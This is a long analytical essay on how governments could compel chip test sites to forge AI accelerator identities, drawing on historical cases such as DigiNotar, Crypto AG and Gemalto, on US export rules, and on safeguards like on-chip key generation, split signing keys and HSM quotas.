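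On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Dongguan lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). It is probably right about the second point in practice, because a Dutch court can collect fines from a company with assets in Europe but can't send anyone into a plant in Dongguan.

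The parent has since removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025, and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, still thinks the two halves could reunite (Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026)).

### What Nexperia proves about test sites

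The case shows that a parent company can lose control of a test site within days. The date after which Nexperia would no longer vouch for Dongguan's products fell six days after the court suspended Zhang, and customers did not get a usable cut-off until three weeks after that. An AI chip designer in the same position would have to assume that it had lost control of any CA inside the plant, and that any certificate the CA signed during those three weeks might be false.

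The case is weaker evidence about government orders. China's export ban was an official act, but no public evidence shows that officials told the Dongguan managers to break with head office. The managers may have been protecting their jobs, obeying Wingtech, or guessing what Beijing wanted. Nobody has reported that an intelligence agency invoked its statutory right to assistance.

No one alleged that the plant forged cryptographic identities, since its products have none. The Chinese managers also had a Chinese owner to side with. Staff at a test house owned by an American company would have no Chinese shareholder to justify defying head office, so they might hesitate longer.

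Nexperia's remaining leverage came from what it had kept outside China. It could stop sending wafers, and that hurt the plant for months until the managers found local suppliers. A designer such as Nvidia with a CA abroad would have more durable leverage, because Chinese foundries can't make signatures that chain to its root.

### Compelled web certificates

Websites also prove their identity with certificate chains, but a browser accepts more than a hundred roots, which belong to companies and governments in many countries. Nearly any of these roots can be used to certify any site, so a government needs only one cooperative CA to impersonate a foreign bank. To forge a chip's identity, it would need a CA under that chip designer's root.

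In their 2010 paper *Certified Lies*, security researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm called this danger the "compelled certificate creation attack". They argued that officials in many countries can order companies to help with surveillance, and that signing a false certificate takes a certificate authority almost no effort. A government agency can then place itself between the target and the website, present the false certificate, and read everything while the browser shows a secure connection.

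Their main evidence was a brochure that Soghoian had picked up at a trade show for police and intelligence agencies. In it, an Arizona company, Packet Forensics, advertised a small interception device into which an agency could load a site's real key, perhaps obtained by court order, or a "look-alike" one. The brochure shows what the vendor expected agencies to buy, but not that a CA had ever signed a false certificate for such a device, which would also work with keys an agency got in some other way. Soghoian and Stamm acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of the attack in use.

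They also wrote a browser add-on that warned users when a site's certificate changed to one from a CA in a different country. The add-on would give no warning if a government compelled the CA that the site already used. A similar check would miss false identities from a compelled chip plant, because they would come from the CA that always signs that plant's chips.

Sixteen years later there is still no well-documented case of a government ordering a commercial web CA to sign a false certificate, though some cases come close. In December 2013 Google discovered unauthorised certificates for several of its domains, issued under a CA run by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. The agency blamed human error and said the finance ministry had used the certificates to inspect traffic on its own network with users' knowledge. Whatever the motive, a state's own issuer had certified false websites,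 and outsiders found out because Google's browser had a list of the keys Google really used.

A 2023 case is more troubling for anyone who relies on a CA abroad. The operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers in Germany, found that somebody had been intercepting its encrypted connections for up to six months. The interceptor used valid certificates from Let's Encrypt, an American CA that issues them automatically to whoever can show control of a site. The interceptor evidently controlled enough of the network to pass that check. The operators suspected that German police had given the hosting companies an order, but nobody has confirmed this. If they were right, the authorities never had to approach the CA. A government could likewise compel a test house to send false requests to a CA overseas without approaching the CA itself.

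### Kazakhstan's attempts to impose a state certificate

Kazakhstan had no CA that foreign browsers trusted, so it tried to make its citizens install a government certificate. In late 2015 the main telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, announced that internet users would need a "national security certificate" from 1 January 2016. It soon withdrew the announcement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also received a request to add a Kazakh government root to its list of trusted CAs but didn't add it.

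The government tried again in July 2019. Mobile operators in the capital told customers to install the certificate, which would let the authorities decrypt and re-encrypt their web traffic. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured the interception from outside and found that it targeted 37 domains, mostly social media and messaging sites. The interception stopped after about three weeks, and officials described it as a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple then changed their browsers to reject the certificate even if a user had installed it. When the authorities tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, those companies and Microsoft blocked it in under two weeks.

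Kazakhstan failed because it controlled neither the root nor the software that did the checking, so it had to act in public. A state that set up its own root for AI chips would face the same problem if a hospital in Germany checked them. It would succeed only with checkers it could command, such as data centres on its own territory. A state that wants to deceive foreigners therefore has a strong reason to use a plant or CA they already trust.

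### Stolen SIM keys and a company owned by spies

Every phone's SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone network holds a copy. The SIM manufacturer creates both copies, so its systems handle the keys of millions of phone users. Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company, made about two billion SIM cards a year. In February 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, published documents from Edward Snowden indicating that British and American intelligence had hacked the company and taken keys in bulk in 2010. With the keys, an agency could decrypt intercepted phone traffic without a network's help.

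Gemalto investigated for less than a week. It said it had reasonable grounds to believe the two agencies had attacked it, but that they had reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale. Security experts doubted that anyone could be so sure so quickly about events five years earlier. The documents show most clearly that two governments wanted to steal a factory's keys, even though the factory belonged to a company in friendly countries.

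Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, working with Swiss television, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption so that they could read those customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

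Some of Crypto AG's customers had long been suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he didn't know the secret. Most of the staff didn't know it either, which is a large part of why the operation lasted. Because the agencies owned the company, they could choose the few people who were told.

### When a state would choose theft or ownership

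A legal order suits a state when the plant is on its territory, when the state wants something that doesn't yet exist, or when it may have to explain in court how it got its evidence. But employees then learn what the state is after, and some might talk or leave. The company might also withdraw a product rather than comply, as Apple did with its encrypted backups in Britain.

Theft avoids those witnesses and works across borders. Neither Britain nor the United States could simply order a Dutch company to surrender its customers' keys, and if they had asked the Dutch government, more people would have known. Theft is also attractive at home, where officials could serve an order but would rather the plant had nothing to disclose to a foreign auditor. But a thief gets only what the plant stores. Where chips generate their own keys and an HSM protects the CA's signing key, the state would need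 people inside who can make the HSM sign.

Better key handling may therefore push states from theft towards orders, which involve more people and are harder to hide. Past key handling may also explain the lack of precedent for such orders. For most of the past few decades, factories kept secrets in files, and an agency that could copy the files had no reason to command the factory.

Taking ownership of a company is slow and expensive. The CIA and BND waited years for the chance to buy Crypto AG and then had to keep a real business running, but they could influence the design of every machine. A state that bought a test house would have a say in who runs the provisioning line, who audits it and what goes in its records, but not in how identities work, because the chip's designer decides that.

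This makes it hard to judge an owner's motive from outside. Ordinary business reasons explain well why TongFu bought AMD's plants and why state funds joined in buying KYEC's Suzhou subsidiary, but a state that bought a test house to forge identities would give the same reasons. Outsiders can't infer the motive from the purchase price either, since Crypto AG cost the agencies only a few million dollars.

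### Who noticed first

| Case | Time until the people relying on it could know | Who noticed or revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch order to Nexperia, 2025 | 12 days | The Dutch ministry announced it |
| Dongguan's break with head office, 2025 | Nine days to the first press reports of a warning, three weeks to a precise one | The parent company |
| French false certificates, 2013 | Unclear | Google |
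| Interception of jabber.ru, 2023 | Up to six months | The service's own operators |
| Kazakhstan's certificate, 2019 | None | The mobile operators told their customers |
| Gemalto, 2010 | About five years | Journalists with leaked documents |
| Crypto AG, 1970 | About 50 years for proof, less for suspicion | Engineers inside, then journalists |

Secrecy depended mostly on how many people had to cooperate. Kazakhstan needed the cooperation of every phone user and had no secrecy, while Crypto AG's owners needed only a handful of managers and kept their secret for decades. Forging chip identities would require perhaps a dozen people on a test floor, or two if the plant doesn't separate duties.

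The quickest discoveries came from people who knew which certificates were genuine. Google recognised that the French certificates weren't its own. The jabber.ru operators investigated after one of the interceptor's certificates expired and users saw a warning, so a more careful interceptor might have continued for longer. In the theft and ownership cases, the victims couldn't make such a comparison, because their keys and machines were the ones the manufacturer had supplied. Customers would have the same problem if their chips' keys were cloned.

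No routine outside audit uncovered any of these cases. DigiNotar, a Dutch web CA, had passed its audits, yet hackers broke into it in the summer of 2011 and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one of them against Google users in Iran. DigiNotar detected the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and told nobody. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why his browser was rejecting Gmail's certificate. Within days browser makers were dropping DigiNotar's root certificates and the Dutch government had taken over its operations. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

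## How to weigh a site's location when deciding whether to trust a chip

DigiNotar passed its audits before hackers broke in, and few chip buyers could audit a test house. But a buyer can usually find out where a plant is and who owns it. The American government already relies on those two facts when it decides whose statements about a chip to accept.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS was worried about customers who lie to foundries. BIS (2025) describes a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would make the foundry suspicious, then pays a test house to build it into a package powerful enough to need an export licence. The foundry never sees the finished chip. Even a foundry that does its own packaging may have a contract that stops it from analysing the design files.

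The rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, therefore starts from suspicion. When a foundry or test house exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The exporter can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- **The designer has the right status.** BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia and AMD. Others count as "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country that Washington trusts on export controls, have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and let the foundry report on them to BIS.
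- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved test house packages the chip.** The test house makes the same attestation.

Country Group D:5 lists the countries under an American arms embargo. It includes China, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

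The plant estimates the transistor count by multiplying the density of the manufacturing process by the area of the die. With invented figures, for example, a die of 200 square millimetres with 130 million transistors per square millimetre has 26 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of those dies in one package have 52 billion, which is over it. A test house that reported only one die would make a restricted chip look unrestricted.

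The attestation resembles a device certificate, because somebody at a plant makes a statement about a chip and people far away rely on it. BIS uses location in two ways to decide which statements to believe. For a foundry, it looks at where the chip is packaged, so a Taiwanese foundry can vouch for a chip it packaged in Taiwan but not for the same chip packaged at its own plant in China. A test house can't join the approved list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, because such companies are "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries.

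BIS doesn't say who would apply the pressure, and it is referring to inaccurate information about a chip's performance. But the same reasoning applies to certificates, because BIS assumes that honest staff might have to sign something false.

The first approved list had 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Malaysia's KESM. KYEC wasn't on it, possibly only because the attestation depends on packaging and KYEC is best known for testing. A company that applies and fails faces no new licence requirement.

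TongFu can't apply, and its Chinese headquarters should also disqualify the Penang joint venture, even though that plant is in Malaysia. AMD's chips don't need an attestation from Penang, because AMD is an approved designer. However, the licence exception that lets foundries send restricted chips abroad for further production excludes recipients with a Chinese parent. A foundry would therefore seem to need a licence to send restricted accelerators to Penang for testing.

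A buyer shouldn't treat the approved list as a list of safe places to provision keys. BIS considered each company's ownership, headquarters, trade in chips and record on export controls, but it published nothing about how plants store signing keys. A plant can count transistors honestly and still keep its CA's key in an ordinary file.

### How the rule changed in 2026

The foundry rule still applies, in a stricter form. People easily confuse it with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which came out the same week and set chip export limits for most of the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) confirmed in the middle of this year that the foundry rule remained in effect.

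BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule for designers who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, certain countries. These are the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which already needed licences for advanced chips, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a transistor count from the foundry or an approved test house no longer frees these designers' chips from the presumption. The designer generally has to be approved or authorised.

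Until November, if a start-up in Singapore designed a 20-billion-transistor chip for cameras, for example, ASE could package it in Taiwan, attest to its transistor count and ship it. Now, unless the start-up gets approval from BIS, its manufacturers need a licence to ship the chip anywhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in Israel face the same disruption, because only companies from Taiwan and two groups of trusted countries can count as authorised.

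BIS accepts a chip designer's location in a trusted country only as a temporary substitute for reviewing the company itself. Under the original rule, a designer from a trusted country could count as authorised until 13 April 2026 without applying for approval. After that date it had to apply, and its status would lapse 180 days later if BIS hadn't approved it. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December.

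Under another American rule, BIS has considered licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, case by case since January 2026. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips' performance before export, under the final rule in the Federal Register (2026). The chips therefore spend time under American jurisdiction after they leave the factory, which an American official has good reason to like and a Chinese buyer might dislike. A laboratory can't easily replace a key that is already in a chip's fuses, but the buyer can't see what else happened at the laboratory.

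### Questions to ask about a site

A buyer who cares about chip identities has to look at things that BIS didn't ask about, most importantly what the site holds. A plant with no keys, no signing equipment and no login to a CA can't produce an identity, whatever the local law allows. A Suzhou plant that only attaches heat spreaders is safer for this purpose than an Arizona plant that runs a CA.

If the site does hold something useful, the buyer can estimate the danger by multiplying three chances:

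*chance of a usable forgery in a year = chance that a state tries × chance that the site gives in × chance that nobody notices in time*

Whether a state tries to force a factory to forge chip identities depends mostly on its motive. It may want a particular buyer's data, chips that it can't buy openly, or nothing from this plant. Motive can also change much faster than law. When BIS added Malaysia and Singapore to the destinations that require an export licence, a false identity became more valuable to anyone smuggling chips through them.

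Whether a site gives in to a government depends mostly on legal powers and the courts. The buyer should check what each government with power over the plant, its owner or its staff could demand. Most of these countries have a clear legal basis for ordering a plant to hand over stored keys, but few have one for ordering it to sign something false. Independent courts help most if the plant can challenge an order before it has to comply, as Apple did in 2016.

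How long a forgery lasts depends on secrecy duties and the chance of detection. Singapore's police powers don't stop a plant from telling its customer about an order, while Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill would. A forgery is also harder to hide if someone outside the country counts the dies and certificates, or if many employees would have to stay silent.

Suppose a site has a 5% chance of an attempt in a given year, a 40% chance that the plant gives in, and a 50% chance that nobody notices in time. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance per year of a forgery that isn't noticed in time. All three figures are invented, since nobody has a record of past forgeries from which to estimate real ones.

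Multiplying the chances is better than averaging scores out of ten for each question. A government with sweeping powers and no motive is a small risk, and so is a motivated government whose local plant can't do what it asks, but an average would rate both as medium. The three chances affect each other, however. A state that is confident of secrecy is more likely to try, so weak detection may raise two of the chances.

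### Four sites at 1% a year

Suppose a designer has four test sites, each with a CA that can issue valid certificates alone. Suppose also that each site has a 1% chance per year of producing a usable forgery, an invented figure, and that the sites' risks are independent. The chance that all four get through a year without a forgery is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the chance that at least one produces forged identities is 3.9%. Over five years, or twenty site-years, that rises to about 18%.

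Some designs could require two sites, in different countries, to approve each identity. A state would then have to compel both.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One site can issue | 1% | 4.9% |
| Any of four sites can issue | 3.9% | 18% |
| Two sites must both give in, independently | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Two sites must both give in, and the second follows the first 10% of the time | 0.1% | 0.5% |

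The last two rows differ by a factor of ten because of one assumption about how the sites are connected. Two sites might fail together because they have the same owner, an engineer has access to both, or one site's government has influence over the other's.

Two sites can also fail together without any coordination. Suppose each site has a 0.3% chance of failing in 19 years out of 20, but in the remaining year a crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan, raises that chance to 14% at both. Each site's average is still about 1% a year, but the chance that both fail in the same year is now about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the crisis. A designer who looked only at quiet years would badly underestimate that risk.

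When any one site can issue alone, a connection between sites lowers the chance of a failure rather than raising it. If all four sites always failed together, that chance would be 1% a year instead of 3.9%, but any failure would compromise every site.

Choosing chips from a safe site may do little to protect a buyer. A hospital might rent only GPUs that got their identities at the safest of the four sites. If its software accepts any certificate under the designer's root, an attacker can use a forged identity from the riskiest site, and the hospital still faces the full 3.9% risk. It benefits from the safe site only if its software also checks which CA signed the certificate.

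### The same four sites seen by three buyers

No real buyer would give every site the same 1%. Suppose an American designer keeps its root key in California and has test sites in Suzhou, Penang, Singapore and Arizona, each with its own CA. The Penang site has a Chinese majority owner and the Singapore site a Taiwanese one. A buyer can usefully compare these sites by asking which governments each one adds to those that could already forge identities.

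| Site | Washington | Beijing | A hospital in Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou, Chinese-owned | Worst: adds China | Best: its own officials are in charge | Worst: adds China |
| Penang, Chinese majority owner | Poor: adds Malaysia, and China through the owner | Good: it has influence through the owner | Poor: adds Malaysia, and China through the owner |
| Singapore, Taiwanese-owned | Fair: adds Singapore and Taiwan | Poor: adds Singapore and Taiwan | Fair: adds Singapore and Taiwan |
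| Arizona, American-owned | Best: adds nobody | Poor, but it adds nobody, because the root is already in California | Best: adds nobody |

Washington wants to know whether chips have reached China and whether China can read confidential data, so it fears a forged identity from Suzhou for both reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that it put the yearly chance of forgery at 5% for Suzhou, 2% for Penang, 0.5% for Singapore and 0.1% for Arizona. The chance of a forgery at one or more of these sites would then be 7.5% a year. If American checkers refused certificates from the Suzhou CA, that would fall to 2.6%, a reduction of about two thirds.

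Beijing would see the same sites differently. A forged identity that hides a diverted chip doesn't threaten China and may help it. China worries, as it did in the H20 dispute, about what an American company could do under American orders. Moving final test to Suzhou would give China more influence over the chips but little more reason to trust them.

The Chilean hospital's ranking is the least obvious. It should prefer Arizona to Singapore, even though it may distrust Washington as much as Beijing and see Singapore as neutral ground. It already has to trust the United States because of the root, so the Arizona site doesn't expose it to another government. The Singapore site would expose it to at least one more, however well governed Singapore is. For a chip designed in China with its root in Shanghai, the hospital should instead rank Suzhou above Arizona. A neutral buyer therefore can't rank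 sites until it knows who holds the root.

### When rival states check each other's chips

Governments may one day agree to limit the largest AI training runs, and each would then want proof that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how the United States and China might verify compliance. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Chips could also prove their location by signal timing, but this method is only as secure as their private keys. Both methods require a secure supply chain.

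An export check and a treaty check differ in who might cheat. In an export check, the government that trusts the root is checking chips in another country. Under a treaty, the country being checked may also have power over the company that holds the root.

If American-designed chips are in an American data centre, Washington could try to break the agreement by making the designer certify cheap decoys, leaving the decoys in the declared building to respond to checks, and moving the real chips elsewhere. Chinese inspectors who relied on attestation would be trusting the party they had come to check. American-designed chips in China are easier for Washington to verify, provided that no plant under Chinese influence signed their certificates or kept copies of their keys. American inspectors checking Chinese-designed chips in China would have the same problem as Chinese inspectors checking American-designed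 chips in America.

For these reasons, rivals can't simply agree on a list of acceptable sites. A plant in a third country would help only if neither side could pressure its government or owner, and few chip plants meet that condition. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", although they are referring to secure data centres where one side would re-run samples of the other's work.

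In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that an agreement needn't rest on any one of them. The first uses security features inside the chips. They write that this layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing but has "severe security challenges (e.g., untrusted suppliers)", and that states might have to replace insecure chips. Two layers use separate devices that both sides have vetted, some to intercept data passing between chips and others to measure things such as power use. The rest depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

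Power metering still works when a chip's identity has been forged. A decoy that answers identity checks for a powerful GPU while the real one is abroad would have to use about as much electricity as the GPU, and perhaps also produce the results of a real calculation when inspectors ask for one. The layers that rely on staff also work against forgery, since every engineer who helps to forge an identity is a possible whistleblower.

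The six layers are not fully independent, however. A state that can order a plant to forge identities can also threaten the engineers who might report it, so two layers could fail together. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. They expect that cheats could get around the hardware-based layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The layers that rely on staff could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

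More simply, inspectors could start by watching each chip perform a heavy calculation, having it sign a random number, and recording its public key. That would link the key to a real chip and rule out decoys that day. But if the plant had kept a copy of the private key, a clone could replace the chip as soon as the inspectors left. The agreement would therefore still need cameras, seals or repeat visits, and with those in place the chip's identity would be more a convenience than a proof.

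If a valid identity needed signatures from both an American and a Chinese site, either government would need its rival's help to forge one. The 0.01% figure, which assumes the sites are independent, is therefore more believable for these two sites than for two in allied countries whose governments do each other favours. But either side could also stop the other from getting new chips by refusing to sign.

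### The objection that location is a poor proxy

You can't tell how a plant behaves from its location. Gemalto was in friendly territory, but British and American agencies still hacked it, if the leaked documents are right. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from neutral Switzerland. A well-run plant in Malaysia may guard its keys better than a careless one in Texas. American regulators have reached a similar conclusion about finished chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) sums up the November rule by saying that a chip's location is "only part of the story", because a Chinese company can rent a chip in another country without moving it.

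Rules about location can also protect domestic industry in the name of security. About three quarters of the 33 designers that BIS approved at the start are American. The test-house list is weaker evidence of this, since most of its 24 companies are Asian. But the rules do disadvantage allies. The Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that the November rule sharply reduced a fast track for chips designed in third countries, and that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean test houses. American companies aren't sure that they benefit either. In its comment on the January rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that other governments were negotiating preferential market access for their own companies while Washington had negotiated none.

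A plant's location and ownership show who could force its staff to forge chip identities and what the staff could do about it. A buyer can't learn this from the plant's record, because a good record shows only how the staff behave when nobody is forcing them. The engineers in Suzhou may be as honest as those in Arizona and still have fewer ways to refuse. Gemalto's case shows that location doesn't predict theft, so a buyer has to assess that risk from the way the plant stores its keys.

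The charge of protectionism is harder to answer. One sign that a rule isn't protectionist is that the government applies the same questions to its own plants. BIS has no reason to ask what Washington could order a plant in Arizona to do, so a foreign buyer has to ask that itself. Another sign is that a company can satisfy the rule by changing how it works. BIS allows test houses from most countries to apply, but it excludes every company with a Chinese parent, however carefully the company operates.

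That exclusion is easier to defend for transistor counts than for chip identities. BIS has to trust the people who report a count, whatever equipment the plant uses, but a chip's designer can decide how much its identity depends on the plant. If a rule treated a Suzhou plant that only sends certificate requests to a CA abroad the same as one that signs certificates itself, it would give neither the plant nor the designer a reason to choose the safer arrangement.

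## Safeguards that limit what an order can achieve

A chip designer can't stop a government from giving orders to a test house, but it can limit in advance what those orders could achieve. The test of a safeguard is what the staff still couldn't do if they obeyed an order in full. A rule telling them to refuse fails this test.

### The site and its owner

The designer decides which company will test its chips and where, and so which governments can give the plant orders. However, a plant that complies with an order can still do everything its equipment allows. A designer that rules out many sites will probably pay more and wait longer for capacity. The choice can also stop working as a safeguard when a plant changes owners, as the plants in Suzhou and Penang did. A contract could at least require the plant to return the signing equipment before a sale closes.

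OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, written for an open-source security chip, does not rely on either the foundry or the test house to keep the chip's secrets, but it assumes that they won't collude to defeat the check that lets signing equipment recognise a genuine chip. Two unrelated companies have little reason to collude, but a government with power over both could order each to hand over its part. A designer whose wafers come from Taiwan therefore gains some protection by testing them in another country, though less if the test house has a Taiwanese parent company.

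### Keys that stay in the chip

Before an OpenTitan chip makes its own keys, the tester loads a small program into it. The chip runs the program only if its built-in keys can verify the program's signature. The chip then generates its secrets from its own source of randomness, stores them and locks the fuses. It sends out only a public key and a check value like the one in Caliptra's requests.

The plant has no private keys to copy or hand over, and its staff can't alter the program because they can't sign the changes. The government would need an assistance order against whoever signs the program, most likely the designer.

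The cost is modest because the chip needs only a reliable source of randomness and some extra circuitry. It may save the factory money. In 2022, Google gave Android phone makers the option to stop putting private keys into phones at the factory, and said it would make the change compulsory with Android 13. Bires (2022) explained in *Upgrading Android Attestation* that factories would collect only public keys, relieving them of "having to manage secrets".

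In a Caliptra chip, the plant might still learn or choose the secret seed behind the identity key. The Open Compute Project, which publishes Caliptra's main specification, counts false seeds from a malicious manufacturer as a threat. It counters this by scrambling the seed with a key built into the circuits of every chip of that class, so someone who knew only the seed couldn't work out the identity key. But the foundry has the circuit layout, so a government that controlled both the foundry and the plant might obtain both the seed and the scrambling key.

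When chips make their own keys, the foundry is also the main remaining weakness. It could alter the circuit so that the "random" numbers used to make keys are predictable, and the chip would still pass every test. According to Baker and colleagues, checking a scanned chip layout against its design is an open research problem. A foundry would have to make such a change months before the chips reached a customer, so a government couldn't use this method to get the keys of chips already in service.

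### Certificates signed in another country

Chips that make their own keys prevent cloning, but a certificate authority at the plant can still certify keys that aren't in genuine chips. The designer can move the certificate authority out of the plant. Digital Content Protection (2025), the company that licenses the HDCP copy-protection system for video, describes a separate facility that generates and signs the device certificates. The facility sends them to the test house through a secure file server or cloud service, and the test house writes them into the chips.

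If that facility is abroad, the host government can't get the signing key by requisitioning the plant, but it can still order the staff to send false requests. For example, according to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), an untrusted test site could copy a new chip's identifier when the chip first powers on and use it to register a counterfeit. The paper's proposed scheme still relies on an HSM at the site for the chip's first secure contact with the outside.

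A CA abroad therefore needs a way to recognise a real chip without trusting the plant. The check value provides one if the CA verifies it abroad and the plant never learns the secret behind it. Google has planned another for phones. In Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, it asks phone makers to upload the public key of every phone they build. In a later phase, the processor's maker will also collect or certify the key at its own facility, so registering a false key would need help from both manufacturers. An AI chip designer could copy this by recording each public key at wafer test in Taiwan and again at final test in Malaysia, provided the chip can make its key by wafer test.

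Remote signing makes production depend on a network. OpenTitan keeps its signing equipment on the factory floor, where it can store messages until a broken connection recovers. A designer with a certificate authority abroad could instead have the plant collect certificate requests for the authority to sign in batches. Chips could also ship without certificates. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes this arrangement for chips built for one large buyer. The vendor sends the requests securely to the buyer, who signs them when the chips arrive, so the test house never holds a certificate it could misuse.

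### Signing that needs several countries

A CA abroad is still subject to the government of its own country. The designer can reduce that risk by splitting the signing key between sites in different countries, so that no site ever uses the whole key.

The arithmetic is simplest for RSA, a common type of signature. The private key is a number *d*. To sign a message *m*, the signer raises *m* to the power *d*, divides by a public number *n* and keeps the remainder. If *n* is 33, *d* is 7 and *m* is 2, then 2 to the seventh power is 128, and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, which is the signature.

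If the 7 is split into 3 and 4, one site calculates 2³ = 8 and the other 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128 again, and so the same signature. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so neither site can guess the other's part. Caliptra uses other types of signature, which are harder to split. A designer could avoid the problem by having two CAs sign separately, but then every customer's software would have to require both signatures.

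The sites can also share a key so that any two out of three can sign. If each site is in a different country, the choice determines how many governments must cooperate to forge identities and how many can halt production:

| Sites that must sign | Governments needed to forge | Governments needed to stop signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

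A two-of-three rule is usually better than a two-of-two rule because a single government or power cut can't stop production. Rivals such as the United States and China might still insist on two-of-two, since neither would accept being outvoted.

A quorum has two weaknesses that this table doesn't show. If every signer relies only on the test house's word, a false request will get all the signatures it needs. The signers need evidence from elsewhere, such as a list of good dies that the foundry sends them directly. The root key must also be split. If the designer holds it alone in California, a government order can force the designer to create a new CA and bypass the quorum.

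*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that "a quorum of states" could control the rules that future AI chips enforce. That would need much more than shared signing, because the states would also have to trust the supply chain that made the chips. Shared signing itself adds little protection if the signers' governments do each other favours.

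### Quotas in the signing equipment

A designer that keeps a CA at the test house, perhaps because the network is unreliable, can limit how many signatures the CA issues. Some HSMs can already restrict how many times a key may be used. The designer, working from abroad, would authorise a number of signatures, and the HSM would reject any requests beyond that number.

Suppose the foundry sends a test house 10,000 dies a week, and the designer authorises 10,000 signatures. If 3% of the dies fail, the test house needs only 9,700 certificates, so a government could order it to use the other 300 signatures for forged identities. That would produce 3,900 forged identities in 13 weeks. Without a quota, a hardware security module (HSM) that signs 100 certificates a second would produce that many in 39 seconds.

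The designer can tighten the limit by giving the HSM a list of expected chips. OpenTitan's cloud service sends the signing equipment an encrypted list of chip identifiers. If the equipment signs only once for each identifier, every forged identity has to take the place of a chip that failed or that the plant held back.

An assistance order defeats a quota if someone at the plant can raise it, so the administrator's credentials should be held in another country. Staff might also restore the HSM from a backup made when its counter was lower, unless the equipment prevents this. A well-funded laboratory might eventually extract the key from a requisitioned HSM, which would make the quota useless. The safeguard also leaves the production line idle whenever the designer fails to renew the authorisation in time.

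### Re-certification by the buyer

The buyer can add a safeguard after delivery. In the Open Compute Project's draft specification, a data-centre operator issues its own certificate for each device it receives, and the operator's software then checks devices against the operator's own root instead of the vendor's.

The operator first sends the new chip a random number, and the chip replies with a certificate request for one of its keys. The request is signed only with that key, which doesn't show that the key is inside this chip. The draft therefore has the chip wrap the request in a second signed message, which includes the random number and whose signature can be traced to the vendor's certificate. If the operator is satisfied, its CA signs a certificate and the operator stores it in the chip.

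In a chip that uses Caliptra, the operator can choose a key that depends on both the factory's secret and "field entropy", random data that the operator writes into fuses after delivery. CHIPS Alliance's reference design has four slots for this data, 32 bytes in all. Someone who copied the factory's secret can't calculate the key without the field entropy.

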